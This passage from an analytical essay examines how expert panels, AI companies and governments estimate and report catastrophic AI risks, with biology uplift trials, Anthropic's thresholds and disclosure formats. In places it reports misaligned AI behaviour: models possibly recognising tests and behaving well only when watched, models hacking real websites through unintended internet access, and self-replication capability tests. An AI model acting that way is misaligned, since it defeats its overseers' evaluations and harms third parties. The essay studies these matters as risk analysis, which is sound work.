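| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Under rapid progress, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, compared with 10% for one caused by AI. The experts therefore attributed most, but not all, of the danger to AI.

The institute summarises the table as a roughly fivefold increase in risk. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold. A single overall risk estimate for each year would have hidden these increases. If progress could only be slow or rapid, and rapid progress had a one-in-four chance, the overall risk by 2030 would be 0.31%, and about four-fifths of it would come from rapid progress.

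The institute also asked about a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050, the median superforecaster 70%, and the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters both apparently put the chance that it happens by 2031, if it happens at all, at one in four. Multiplying the medians gives a crude estimate of about 16% by 2031.

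That is hard to reconcile with the Delphi study. Its panel gave 21.5% to catastrophe from a single category of risk by 2030, with a threshold of a million deaths instead of 50 and the same threshold for money. The most likely explanation is that many Delphi participants were thinking of damage to democracy or privacy, or of losses that build up gradually. Losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025, so five more years at that rate would pass $100 billion without a single disaster. (Much of that crime has nothing to do with AI.)

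The institute's summary of the newer panel gives medians for nearly everything, so a minority with much higher estimates would not show up. The panel's answers could also depend on how the questions were worded. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that different versions of a survey question can produce substantially different answers.

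According to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel, the institute had to revise its report after an error over a "metaprediction", a question that asks people to predict other people's answers. Someone who expects 20% of a panel to choose a scenario may think the scenario itself is more or less than 20% likely.

### What large companies mention

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) compared the Delphi ratings with big companies' public statements in *Unmitigated?*. They took the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 from the next 900, collected 539 annual reports and other documents, and recorded which of the 24 risks each company acknowledged. A company counted as acknowledging a risk if it recognised that the risk existed or was relevant, even if it didn't describe a response.

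Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged no AI risks. Discrimination was the most commonly acknowledged risk, at 41%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 35%. Four companies mentioned dangerous capabilities, and none mentioned the concentration of power or the race between developers, although the experts had ranked all three among the five most severe risks.

The study measured the relationship with Spearman's rho, which compares two rankings. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to zero if they are unrelated. Rho was −0.16, with a 95% interval from −0.54 to 0.28. Saeri and colleagues call severity and acknowledgement uncorrelated, but the interval is also consistent with a fairly strong negative relationship, in which companies mention the worst risks least, or a weak positive one. It does make it unlikely that companies' disclosures follow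 the experts' ranking closely. With the ratings for pragmatic mitigations, rho was −0.26, with a similarly wide interval.

Noise in the expert ranking would tend to pull the correlation towards zero, and the gaps between the top risks are tiny. Companies also have more reason to write about risks that threaten their own business. A bank can lose money to fraud, so its investors expect to read about it, but concentration of power mostly harms people outside the companies that gain from it. The results partly fit this explanation, since companies were more likely to mention a risk if experts considered their sector more vulnerable to it.

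Among the 13 largest publicly listed companies that build general-purpose AI, 11 acknowledged the risk of discrimination and only two acknowledged the risk of misalignment. None of this is good evidence of crowding out. A company that doesn't mention dangerous capabilities has not necessarily replaced them with a reassuring best guess, and it may be managing a risk it doesn't discuss. The sample also excludes OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek because they were not publicly listed.

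### A trial with 153 novices

Experts can be wrong about what AI lets people do, so some researchers have tested it directly. Many of them worry that a chatbot could help someone with little training make a biological weapon. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 specialists and 22 forecasters estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The specialists thought this risk would increase substantially if AI models passed certain tests of ability.

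For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested some of that ability in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had the internet without AI.

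Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that together resemble producing a virus. They had to teach themselves to measure tiny volumes of liquid, keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure genetic material. The researchers who judged the results did not know which participants had used AI.

The main outcome, chosen in advance, was completing all three core tasks (the cells, the DNA and the virus). Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The headline result was no significant difference.

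Dividing one rate by the other gives a risk ratio of 0.79, which on its own suggests that AI made success about a fifth less likely. But the 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial is compatible with AI being a serious hindrance, making no difference, or more than doubling the number of novices who succeed. At the upper end, AI would raise a novice's chance of finishing from 6.6% to about 17%.

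The interval is wide because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds. The 3/n rule describes the same problem for clean test records, where a small number of trials cannot rule out a substantial failure rate.

Other results in the same trial favour AI slightly. In the cell task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group also reached that goal about six days sooner. The researchers tracked 22 steps across the last four tasks, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

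Hong and colleagues then combined all the tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The upper end is the same as before. Under the model, the probability that AI helps at all was about 85%, which gives a very different impression from "no significant difference", although both results describe the same 153 people. The abstract includes the 1.42 and its interval, but anyone who repeats only the headline leaves them out.

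### What the upper end would allow

The harm from novices who try to make a weapon depends on how many try, how often they succeed and how much damage each success does. Suppose that, without AI, there is a 0.1% chance each year that a novice causes an epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The expected loss is 100 deaths a year. If AI changed only the chance of success, the trial's best estimate of 0.79 would reduce that to 79 deaths, and the upper end of 2.62 would raise it to 262. (The 0.1% is invented for the example, but the proportions would be the same for any small starting figure.)

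The upper end of the range deserves attention because underestimating the risk could do much more harm than overestimating it. If the true ratio is 0.79, a precaution wastes some money and inconveniences biologists, but if it is 2.62, going without one leads to an expected 162 extra deaths a year. Companies that cite trials like this in their risk reports should be careful about treating a non-significant result as reassurance.

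The 2.62 figure is also not a reliable estimate of AI's effect on making weapons. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project, and AI might help less, or more, with those steps. The trial measured an average effect, but an attack needs only one unusually capable and persistent person. Hong and colleagues found no sign that heavier users of AI did better at the cell task, which is some evidence against there being a group of novices who benefited enormously. But with nine successes, the trial provides little evidence about rare individuals.

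AI might also change the number of attempts. Someone who would never have tried alone may try with help from a chatbot that seems competent. The trial could not measure this because the researchers paid everyone to take part.

The models are out of date too. Participants began with systems such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 was available only for roughly the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst-case risk from the most advanced models. The interval accounts for chance variation among 153 people in the summer of 2025, but not for better models or more skilled users, so 2.62 is not an upper limit for the models people use now.

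## How AI companies and governments now report severe outcomes

The upper end of the biology trial's range appears next to its headline result, but risk reports from AI companies tend to end with a rating such as "low" or a finding on whether a model has reached a threshold.

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2", which is a capability threshold in the company's policy. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the public report differed from the private version, which METR was allowed to read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private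 version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Strictly speaking, this was an omission rather than crowding out, because the public never saw the other possibility. But the public version reported only which side of the threshold the best guess fell on, and left out the uncertainty.

Readers can check whether any document of this kind describes a severe outcome, gives it a numerical probability rather than only a word such as "unlikely", includes it in the summary, states an upper bound, and requires anyone to act as a result.

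### Just under a factor of two

Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy, a model can reach the threshold for automated research by being able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or through "dramatic acceleration". The second route requires Anthropic to observe or expect AI capabilities improving at twice the rate it would otherwise have expected, and at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling.

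The policy gives the example of a company that, in a normal year, triples its computing power and makes its algorithms three times as efficient. Its models then improve as if they had nine times the computing power. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, which gives 9 × 9, or 81. At 1.97 times the normal rate, the gain is 9^1.97, or about 76. The company would report "reached" if it measured 81 and "not reached" if it measured 76, although nobody can measure AI progress that precisely.

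METR's own study, covering the year to October, also put the acceleration at about two. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the study's range as roughly 1.3 to 3. If that is a 90% interval of a lognormal distribution, the chance that the true factor is above two is about 48%. The study shows how uncertain such an estimate can be, though it came too late to show what Anthropic should have believed in August. "Not yet by a factor of 2" is a fair description of a best guess whether the chance that the true factor is above two is 48% or 2%.

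Experts have interpreted the evidence differently. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. By early November, Anthropic had written in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thought it had probably already been met. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its review. Some of this disagreement reflects the different dates considered, July and October, and the rest is about how much evidence should count as "observing" a doubling.

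Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR adds in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

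A factor of two is also a bigger change than it sounds. In Anthropic's example, if computing power still only triples, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient for a combined 81-fold gain, which is three years of normal algorithmic progress in one. Cotra makes a similar estimate and then works out how much faster the researchers must be working. Because they also need computing power for experiments, in her simple model their speed-up has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or between four and nine times. She raises this to about ten because the easier ideas get used up sooner, and calls the figure very uncertain. Anthropic staff have informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times.

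### What happens to a 20% chance

Suppose evaluators see a 20% chance that a model could significantly help a novice make a biological weapon. If they must show that the model has reached this capability threshold, they will report "not reached" and the model will get ordinary safeguards. If they must show that it hasn't, they will report "reached". Either way, the report will omit the 20% estimate.

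The probability at which a company should adopt stronger safeguards depends on the stakes. Suppose the safeguards cost £50 million and would prevent an expected loss of £1 billion if the model is over the threshold. If there is a 10% chance that it is, the safeguards are worth £100 million, and they stop being worthwhile only below 5%. A company that waited until the model was more likely than not over the threshold would be making a mistake at every probability between 5% and 50%.

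The risk of wrongly clearing a model also grows with the number of models. If a company clears ten models and each clearance has a 10% chance of being wrong, there is a 65% chance of at least one error, assuming the errors are independent. They probably aren't, because the company will use similar tests each time. That lowers the chance of at least one error but makes repeated errors more likely.

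Companies have sometimes applied stronger safeguards when they were unsure whether a model had crossed a risk threshold. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it strengthened protections against biological weapons because it could not rule out that the model needed them. OpenAI did much the same with GPT-5 that August, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Thresholds therefore don't have to hide tail risks, as long as companies also act when they are unsure whether a model has crossed one.

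Anthropic treated an uncertain result on automated research as falling below its threshold. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, but admitted that this was getting harder to rule out and that the assessments were "more subjective than we would like". Models were already scoring near the top of most of the relevant tests. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

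Sixteen people is a very small sample. Even if all of them had answered no, an exact version of the 3/n rule would allow for up to 17% of similar staff answering yes. Their answers are also not independent, because they discuss the same model with each other every day, and they were being asked about their employer's product.

Anthropic hedged its decision by writing a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. It had promised such a report for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold. This seems a sensible response to a 20% chance, since it meets part of the threshold's requirements before anyone has established whether the model crossed it.

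### The case for thresholds

A probability of catastrophe is very hard to check. In the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, the forecasters' and specialists' estimates still differed by more than a hundredfold after long discussion, and no test could have shown who was right. People who disagree that much about catastrophe can still agree on whether a model completed a task.

Thresholds also let a company decide what it will do before a product launch depends on the decision. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary on the August document, Zvi Mowshowitz describes the original idea as an if-then commitment, in which the company does what it said it would if a certain thing happens. He expects companies to find excuses when they are in a hurry to release a model, so he wants them to honour a threshold even when crossing it seems harmless.

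The other advantage is that engineers can work out what to build, which they can't do if they hear only that the risk is "low." If a model can help novices make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic's policy calls for filters on the model's inputs and outputs, controls on who gets exemptions, and continual attempts to break the protections.

These thresholds matter only if crossing them has consequences, and at Anthropic those consequences have become weaker. As GovAI explains, the first version of the policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. The current version separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own. It argues that if careful developers paused, those with the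 weakest protections would set the pace. That may be true, but a non-binding recommendation is a weak trigger for action.

The one firm consequence that remains when a model crosses the automated-research threshold is that Anthropic must get a full external review if the public version of the risk report leaves out information outsiders need to judge the risk. A finding of "not reached" removes that requirement, even when readers of the incomplete report have little besides the finding to rely on. METR reviewed the August report anyway, but the next close call may not get an external review.

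The thresholds have also changed. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that "doubling" referred to progress in AI capabilities, which is harder to double than researchers' productivity. If the term had referred to productivity, a twelvefold speed-up among staff would be far above the threshold. In May Anthropic revised its threshold for new kinds of biological weapon. Mowshowitz worries that the new wording covers only whether a model can replace scarce experts, when there may be other routes to the same weapon. He now takes these documents "seriously" but not "literally". He expects companies to rewrite a threshold when a model that seems harmless has crossed it, but also to act on an obviously dangerous model that is technically below a threshold.

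### What goes into "low"

Anthropic's August report treats misalignment risk as an expected loss. For each kind of misalignment, the company considers how likely it is, how much harm it would do and what share of that harm the safeguards would fail to prevent. The risk is the product of the three. This is the right quantity to estimate, and it gives full weight to tail scenarios. When Anthropic announced these reports in February, it said they would "quantify risk", but the August report states its main claims in words rather than numbers, so readers can't do the multiplication.

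The central claim about the tail is that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Four arguments support this claim, based on earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the current models' training, and tests of their behaviour. Each argument alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

Four moderate pieces of evidence that a model is safe can add up to a strong case. Suppose safety and misalignment start out equally likely, and each piece of evidence is four times as likely to appear if the model is safe as if it is misaligned. One piece would leave a 20% chance of misalignment. Four independent pieces would leave about 0.4%, or odds of 256 to 1 in favor of safety. If all four share a weakness, they may be worth little more than one, and the chance would stay much closer to 20%.

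The assessments may share a weakness. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Mowshowitz thinks this could badly undermine the assessments, especially if a model were dangerous, because a dangerous model would have the most reason to behave well when watched.

He also objects to the claim that harm from unknown pervasive misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". If such misalignment exists undetected, he argues, monitoring has already failed, so the company is unlikely to have mitigated the harm. In that case, the three factors can't be estimated separately. With a 1% chance of a £100 billion loss, the expected loss is £400 million if safeguards fail to prevent 40% of the harm and £900 million if they fail to prevent 90%.

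According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's individual claims implied that this part of the risk was "very low", and the company raised the rating to "low" to allow for uncertainty. A separate claim, about deliberately engineered misalignment, was already "low", so the total could hardly have been lower. It is good that uncertainty affected the headline rating, but a reader who knows only that "very low" became "low" can't tell whether the models got worse, the evidence got weaker or the company became more careful. The category had also changed, since Anthropic's February report called the section "Sabotage".

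Three METR staff, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, reviewed the section. They explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that they worked only from the internal version of the report and that Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

The chemical and biological section contained a more concrete surprise. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the filters had not been running on contractors' conversations. The gap lasted eleven months, and rud.is notes that Anthropic raised its earlier rating after discovering it, though still to no more than "low". The February estimate had assumed that a safeguard was working when part of it was switched off, which better tests of the model would not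 have revealed.

Mowshowitz points to 141,006 cases during testing in which a model had unintended internet access. Three of them led to the hacking of real websites. Anthropic noticed only when it searched its old records after an incident at OpenAI. A random check of 10,000 of those cases would have had an 80% chance of missing all three.

Journalists did not always repeat the reassuring word. Constantin's headline was about the filters. In October the Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026) led with the severe outcomes in Anthropic's share prospectus, where the company warned that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. Companies have to warn investors in a prospectus about what could go wrong, and they usually do so without giving probabilities. These are only two articles,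 but they suggest that reporters will lead with a severe outcome or a safety failure if a company states it plainly.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks three areas where models could cause such harm: biology and chemistry, cyber attacks, and AI that improves itself. A model rated "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated "Critical" also needs them during development.

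OpenAI's framework does not call for a probability. For GPT-5, OpenAI reported that it lacked definitive evidence of a dangerous capability but would take precautions anyway. The decision was cautious, but "no definitive evidence" could describe a 5% chance or a 60% chance.

OpenAI (2026) said in May that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. It also published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, partly as the public summary that the EU's code of practice calls for. OpenAI says the two documents together describe its practices, so reading only one gives an incomplete picture.

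Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a severe risk unless the company adds protections. The company also sets lower alert thresholds as a warning. In November 2025 it reported that Gemini 3 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyber attacks but not the critical level. Using two thresholds allows three possible results, which preserves a little more information than a single yes or no.

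The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework added "tracked capability levels" and a stronger security standard. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, calls the update an improvement but says the framework still depends on the company's own judgement, with limited outside accountability. Google DeepMind issued a press release for every earlier version but not for this one.

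### Governments and international bodies

The second International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026 by a large panel of experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes scenarios in which people lose control of AI. This is better than most of the consensus assessments in Patt's climate study, which left out the collapse of the ice sheet. The report explains that experts disagree widely about how likely such scenarios are, and it does not give an overall probability. That is honest, but it leaves a minister who wants to compare loss of control with a pandemic without a probability to use.

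Britain's 2026 risk register classes AI as a chronic risk, so AI has no likelihood band of its own. A planner can look up the chance of a catastrophic pandemic but not how much of that chance comes from AI.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, mostly reports on capabilities. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, for example, shows that models' success rate on tests of the skills needed to copy themselves rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. This is useful evidence about one step toward a disaster, but the 60% is not the chance of an escape, because the tests took place in controlled settings and a real model would also have to attempt one.

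The most extreme official picture was a chart of American income per person up to 2050, which Mark Wynne and Lillian Derr of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas published in June 2025. One line continued the historical trend, and another added a modest boost from AI. Two more showed what might happen if machines surpassed human intelligence. Income rose steeply in one and fell to zero in the other because humans had gone extinct.

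The chart later spread widely online, probably because central banks rarely include human extinction in their charts. Anyone who saw only the chart could have thought the bank gave all four lines equal weight. In the text, Wynne and Derr said there was little evidence for putting much weight on either extreme and preferred a scenario in which AI adds 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth for a decade.

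The argument depends on what "much weight" means. Ten years of that extra growth would make incomes about 3% higher. A 3% chance of extinction, the line that falls to zero, would cancel that gain in expected income, even counting only extinction's effect on income. Wynne and Derr may well think the chance is far below 3%, but their article doesn't give a number. The median AI researcher in the 2023 survey put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 5%, though over a longer period.

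The table lists the answers to the five questions for each of these documents. They are ten prominent examples, so they can't show what is typical of companies or governments.

| Document | Severe outcome | Likelihood | In summary or main chart | Upper bound on risk | Action it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic policy, 2026 | Yes, up to existential threats | None | In general terms | No | Some safeguards and reviews |
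| Anthropic risk report, August 2026 | Yes | Words | As ratings | None in main claims | Executives decide |
| OpenAI framework, 2025 | Yes, thousands of deaths | None | Yes | No | Safeguards |
| GPT-5 system card, 2025 | Yes | "No definitive evidence" | Yes | No | Safeguards applied |
| Google DeepMind framework, 2026 | Yes | None | In general terms | No | Plans to reduce risk |
| Gemini 3 Pro report, 2025 | Yes | Threshold result | Yes | No | Further checks |
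| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | Yes, loss of control | Range of opinion | Yes | No | None |
| UK risk register, 2026 | For emergencies AI may worsen | Bands, but not for AI | Not for AI alone | Top of band | Emergency planning |
| AI Security Institute, 2025 | Mainly capabilities | Test scores | As capabilities | No | None |
| Dallas Fed, 2025 | Yes, extinction | "Little" evidence | In main chart | No | None |

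These documents therefore do include severe outcomes, several of them near the front, but they do not indicate how high the probability of those outcomes might be. In the documents that trigger action, the triggers are capabilities, so a company can follow its framework exactly without ever estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

### What the rules require

Of the three main sets of rules, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring an estimate. Companies that sign it agree to estimate the probability and severity of harm from each systemic risk, the code's term for large-scale risks such as loss of control or help with biological weapons. But they can give these estimates in words, so "low probability, high severity" would satisfy the requirement if the company could justify it.

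The code also asks companies to divide each risk into tiers based on capabilities and to decide which tiers are acceptable. It requires a safety margin to allow for the limits of their tests and safeguards. This margin addresses the 20% problem, because a company that used a factor of two as the edge of a tier would have to act well before its best estimate reached 1.97. Companies must also describe what conditions would invalidate their reasons for going ahead. They send the full report to the European Commission's AI Office, and the public gets at most a summary.

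California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is more specific about severity. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of a specified kind. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they set thresholds and assess such risks, and they must summarise their assessments when they release a new model. The law doesn't require them to estimate how probable the harm is. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

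Definitions of severity differ so much that the same word can mislead readers. California's threshold is fifty deaths, OpenAI's framework starts at thousands, and the experts in the Delphi study used a million. Anthropic says in its policy that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and addresses California's definition in separate documents. A risk could be "low" under Anthropic's meaning and considerably higher under California's, because smaller disasters are more likely.

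The White House accord of September 2026 offers the least on either question. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises the two-page text, which six companies signed voluntarily. They agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee the process. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves", while Donald Trump called the accord morally binding.

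None of the four layers requires a company to estimate the probability or severity of a disaster. An auditor might well have caught the bioweapon filters that were off for eleven months, because the auditor's job under the accord is to check whether controls work. But the auditor could also approve every control at a company without asking whether "low" meant one chance in a thousand or one in ten.

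## Ways to present severe, unlikely outcomes, and the evidence for each

Suppose analysts estimate that, over the next five years, a new AI system has a 90% chance of causing no loss, a 9% chance of causing a $1 billion loss and a 1% chance of causing a $500 billion loss. The median and the mode are both zero. The expected loss is $5.09 billion, and about 98% of it comes from the $500 billion case.

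Suppose also that the government can buy two precautions. Better monitoring costs $50 million and would prevent the $1 billion loss, which saves an expected $90 million. An emergency shutdown system costs $2 billion and would halve the chance of the $500 billion loss, which saves an expected $2.5 billion. Both are worth the money, but whether a minister buys them may depend on the headline.

| Headline | What a reader would probably do |
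|---|---|
| "The system will most likely cause no loss" | Buy neither precaution |
| "The expected loss is $5.09 billion" | Set aside about $5 billion, or look for precautions without knowing which loss to prevent |
| "No loss is most likely, but there is a 1% chance of a $500 billion loss" | Ask about the worst case and consider the shutdown system first |

A reserve of $5 billion would be more than enough in 99 cases out of 100 and would cover 1% of the loss in the remaining case. The third headline is the best, although its readers may overlook the cheap monitoring. These reactions are guesses based on the arithmetic, not experimental results.

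### A severe case in the first paragraph

The third type of headline places a severe case beside the central estimate. The author picks the case that adds most to the expected loss and states its size, probability and the period it covers. The climate modellers' one-paragraph explainer on their new emissions scenarios nearly follows this format but gives no probability.

The closest test is the American sea-level experiment, in which giving a worst case raised trust only when a best case was given too. This is mild support, because people who trust a forecast may still not prepare, and the range of sea-level forecasts includes a reassuring outcome. In the hypothetical assessment, the best case is the same as the central case, so the author has no better outcome to present alongside the worst case.

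The format fails when someone shortens it, as the GB News headline about the pandemic scenario did. An author can make that harder by keeping the loss and its probability in one phrase. The probability is harder to cut from "a 1% chance of a $500 billion loss" than from "losses could reach $500 billion, although this is unlikely". This advice is a matter of judgement, but following it takes no extra work.

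### Exceedance tables

To make an exceedance table, an analyst lists or simulates the possible losses, sorts them from largest to smallest, and keeps a running total of their probabilities.

| Loss | Chance of a larger loss |
|---|---|
| $0 | 10% |
| $1 billion | 1% |
| $10 billion | 1% |
| $100 billion | 1% |
| $500 billion | 0% |

A reader can calculate the expected loss from this. A 10% chance of losing the first $1 billion adds $0.1 billion, and a 1% chance of losing the next $499 billion adds $4.99 billion, for a total of $5.09 billion.

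Flood engineers have long used exceedance probabilities. Folsom Dam's once-in-500-years flood, for example, has a 0.2% chance of being equalled or exceeded in any year. The doubt about that figure shows a weakness of the format, since a table looks just as authoritative when a number in it is wrong. The last row above has a similar problem. It shows 0% only because the analysts stopped at $500 billion, so "not assessed" would be more accurate.

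None of the reader experiments described earlier used an exceedance table. People interpret "very unlikely" more accurately when a number appears next to it, which favours the format. But half of the British public misread a probability from a fan chart, and some readers would surely add the table's overlapping rows. The table is probably best for specialists, with a sentence in the summary for everyone else.

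### Several scenarios without a favourite

An organisation can also publish several scenarios without ranking them, as the Bank of England did in April 2026. Climate scientists have done this for much longer. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024) describes how the designers of the IPCC's emissions scenarios of 2000 resisted pressure to attach probabilities or name a most likely case. They thought doing so would be misleading, because societies can change their emissions in response to what they learn.

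Unranked scenarios are good for designing a policy. People who disagree about the future can each start from a scenario they find believable and then look at the others. *Catastrophic uncertainty and regulatory impact analysis* (Farber, 2022) describes a computerised version from the research organisation RAND, called robust decision making. Analysts run a plan through hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions, find the conditions under which it fails, redesign it and run it again. The US Bureau of Reclamation and seven states used the method to look for ways to make the Colorado River's water supply less vulnerable.

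Scenarios without probabilities are much worse for deciding how much to spend. A minister who saw only the three outcomes in the invented assessment might treat them as equally likely, which would give an expected loss of $167 billion, about 33 times too high. Another minister might ignore the third outcome. The misuse of RCP8.5 shows that this kind of mistake can last for years. Practitioners of these methods sensibly compromise by leaving probabilities out while people design options and adding them when somebody has to choose.

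### Storylines

A storyline follows one severe case from its causes to its consequences. In its latest full assessment, the IPCC gave probabilities for sea-level rise from processes that scientists understand reasonably well, and used storylines for the ice-sheet processes in which they had low confidence. The storylines showed readers how a very large rise might happen without requiring scientists to invent a probability for it.

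Adding detail to a storyline is risky because each detail makes the story more vivid but less likely. A chain of six events, each with a 70% chance of following from the one before, has only a 12% chance of happening in full. The arsenic experiment suggests that readers may not notice this drop in likelihood if the story is gruesome enough. An author can reduce the problem by describing the mechanism plainly and listing other routes to the same result. It is still unknown whether officials prepare better after reading a storyline, and the IPCC's use of the format doesn't show that they do.

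### Stress tests, forwards and backwards

In an ordinary stress test, a supervisor gives every bank the same severe scenario and measures how much capital each would lose. A reverse stress test starts with the loss, and each bank works out what could cause it. The European Central Bank, which supervises the euro area's largest banks, ran a reverse stress test with 110 of them in 2026 and published the results in *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026).

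Each bank had to explain how a geopolitical event could reduce its main capital ratio by three percentage points, for example from 15% to 12%. The ratio is a bank's highest-quality capital divided by its risk-weighted assets. According to ABBL, the Luxembourg bankers' association, common choices were military conflict and disruption to energy and supply chains, and the banks were generally able to write meaningful scenarios. Cyprus Mail's *ECB finds banks can model geopolitical shocks but gaps remain* (2026) notes that the scenarios had to be plausible and fit each bank's own risks.

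Fixing the loss in advance is a clever way to stop people from dismissing a scenario before they have thought about it. But the method produces no probability, and a bank can choose a cause that needs no expensive remedy. The exercise also had no pass mark. According to Newsquawk's *ECB 2026 geopolitical risk reverse stress test*, the results feed into supervisors' discussions with banks and do not automatically raise capital requirements. The exercise is therefore good evidence that institutions can write severe scenarios about themselves, but it does not yet show that doing so makes them safer.

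An AI company could copy the method with little effort. Its staff would start from a $500 billion loss and list the safeguards that would have to fail together to cause it. The exercise might have prompted someone at Anthropic to check whether the bioweapon filters were running on contractors' conversations, because being switched off is an obvious way for a filter to fail.

### A trigger, an action and an owner

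The last format links a severe case to an observable warning sign, a response and a person responsible for that response. Flood planners in New Zealand and the Netherlands use a version called adaptive pathways. They identify the conditions in which the current plan would fail, such as a sea-level rise of 30 centimetres, and decide in advance what to do next.

The trigger for action has to come well before the failure. If a new barrier takes 15 years to build and the sea rises one centimetre a year, construction must start while the sea is still at least 15 centimetres below the level at which the old barrier fails. The IPCC now publishes the range of dates when the sea might reach a given height, as well as the range of heights for a given date, which helps planners set the trigger.

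For the invented AI system, the entry might read: "If two of our three outside evaluators put the chance of the $500 billion loss above 2%, the head of security suspends access within a day, or explains to the board in writing why not." A reader could check afterwards whether the company had followed this rule.

The case for triggers comes mostly from decisions that went wrong. In February 2020 British ministers had a worst-case scenario for Covid, but the papers and minutes the inquiry has discussed do not show a number of infections at which a named person had to act. Triggers are not a complete remedy. Northern Ireland's health department had a clear warning but no money, and Anthropic has revised its thresholds as models approached them. Triggers also work badly when the danger grows faster than the response, so a company may have to act on an early sign that often turns out to be a false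 alarm.

### Engineering methods for AI

Engineers developed probabilistic risk assessment for systems that fail too rarely to provide much data. It became prominent in the Apollo programme and spread to nuclear power. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) applies it to general-purpose models, which are harder to assess than reactors because nobody can divide them into parts with known failure rates.

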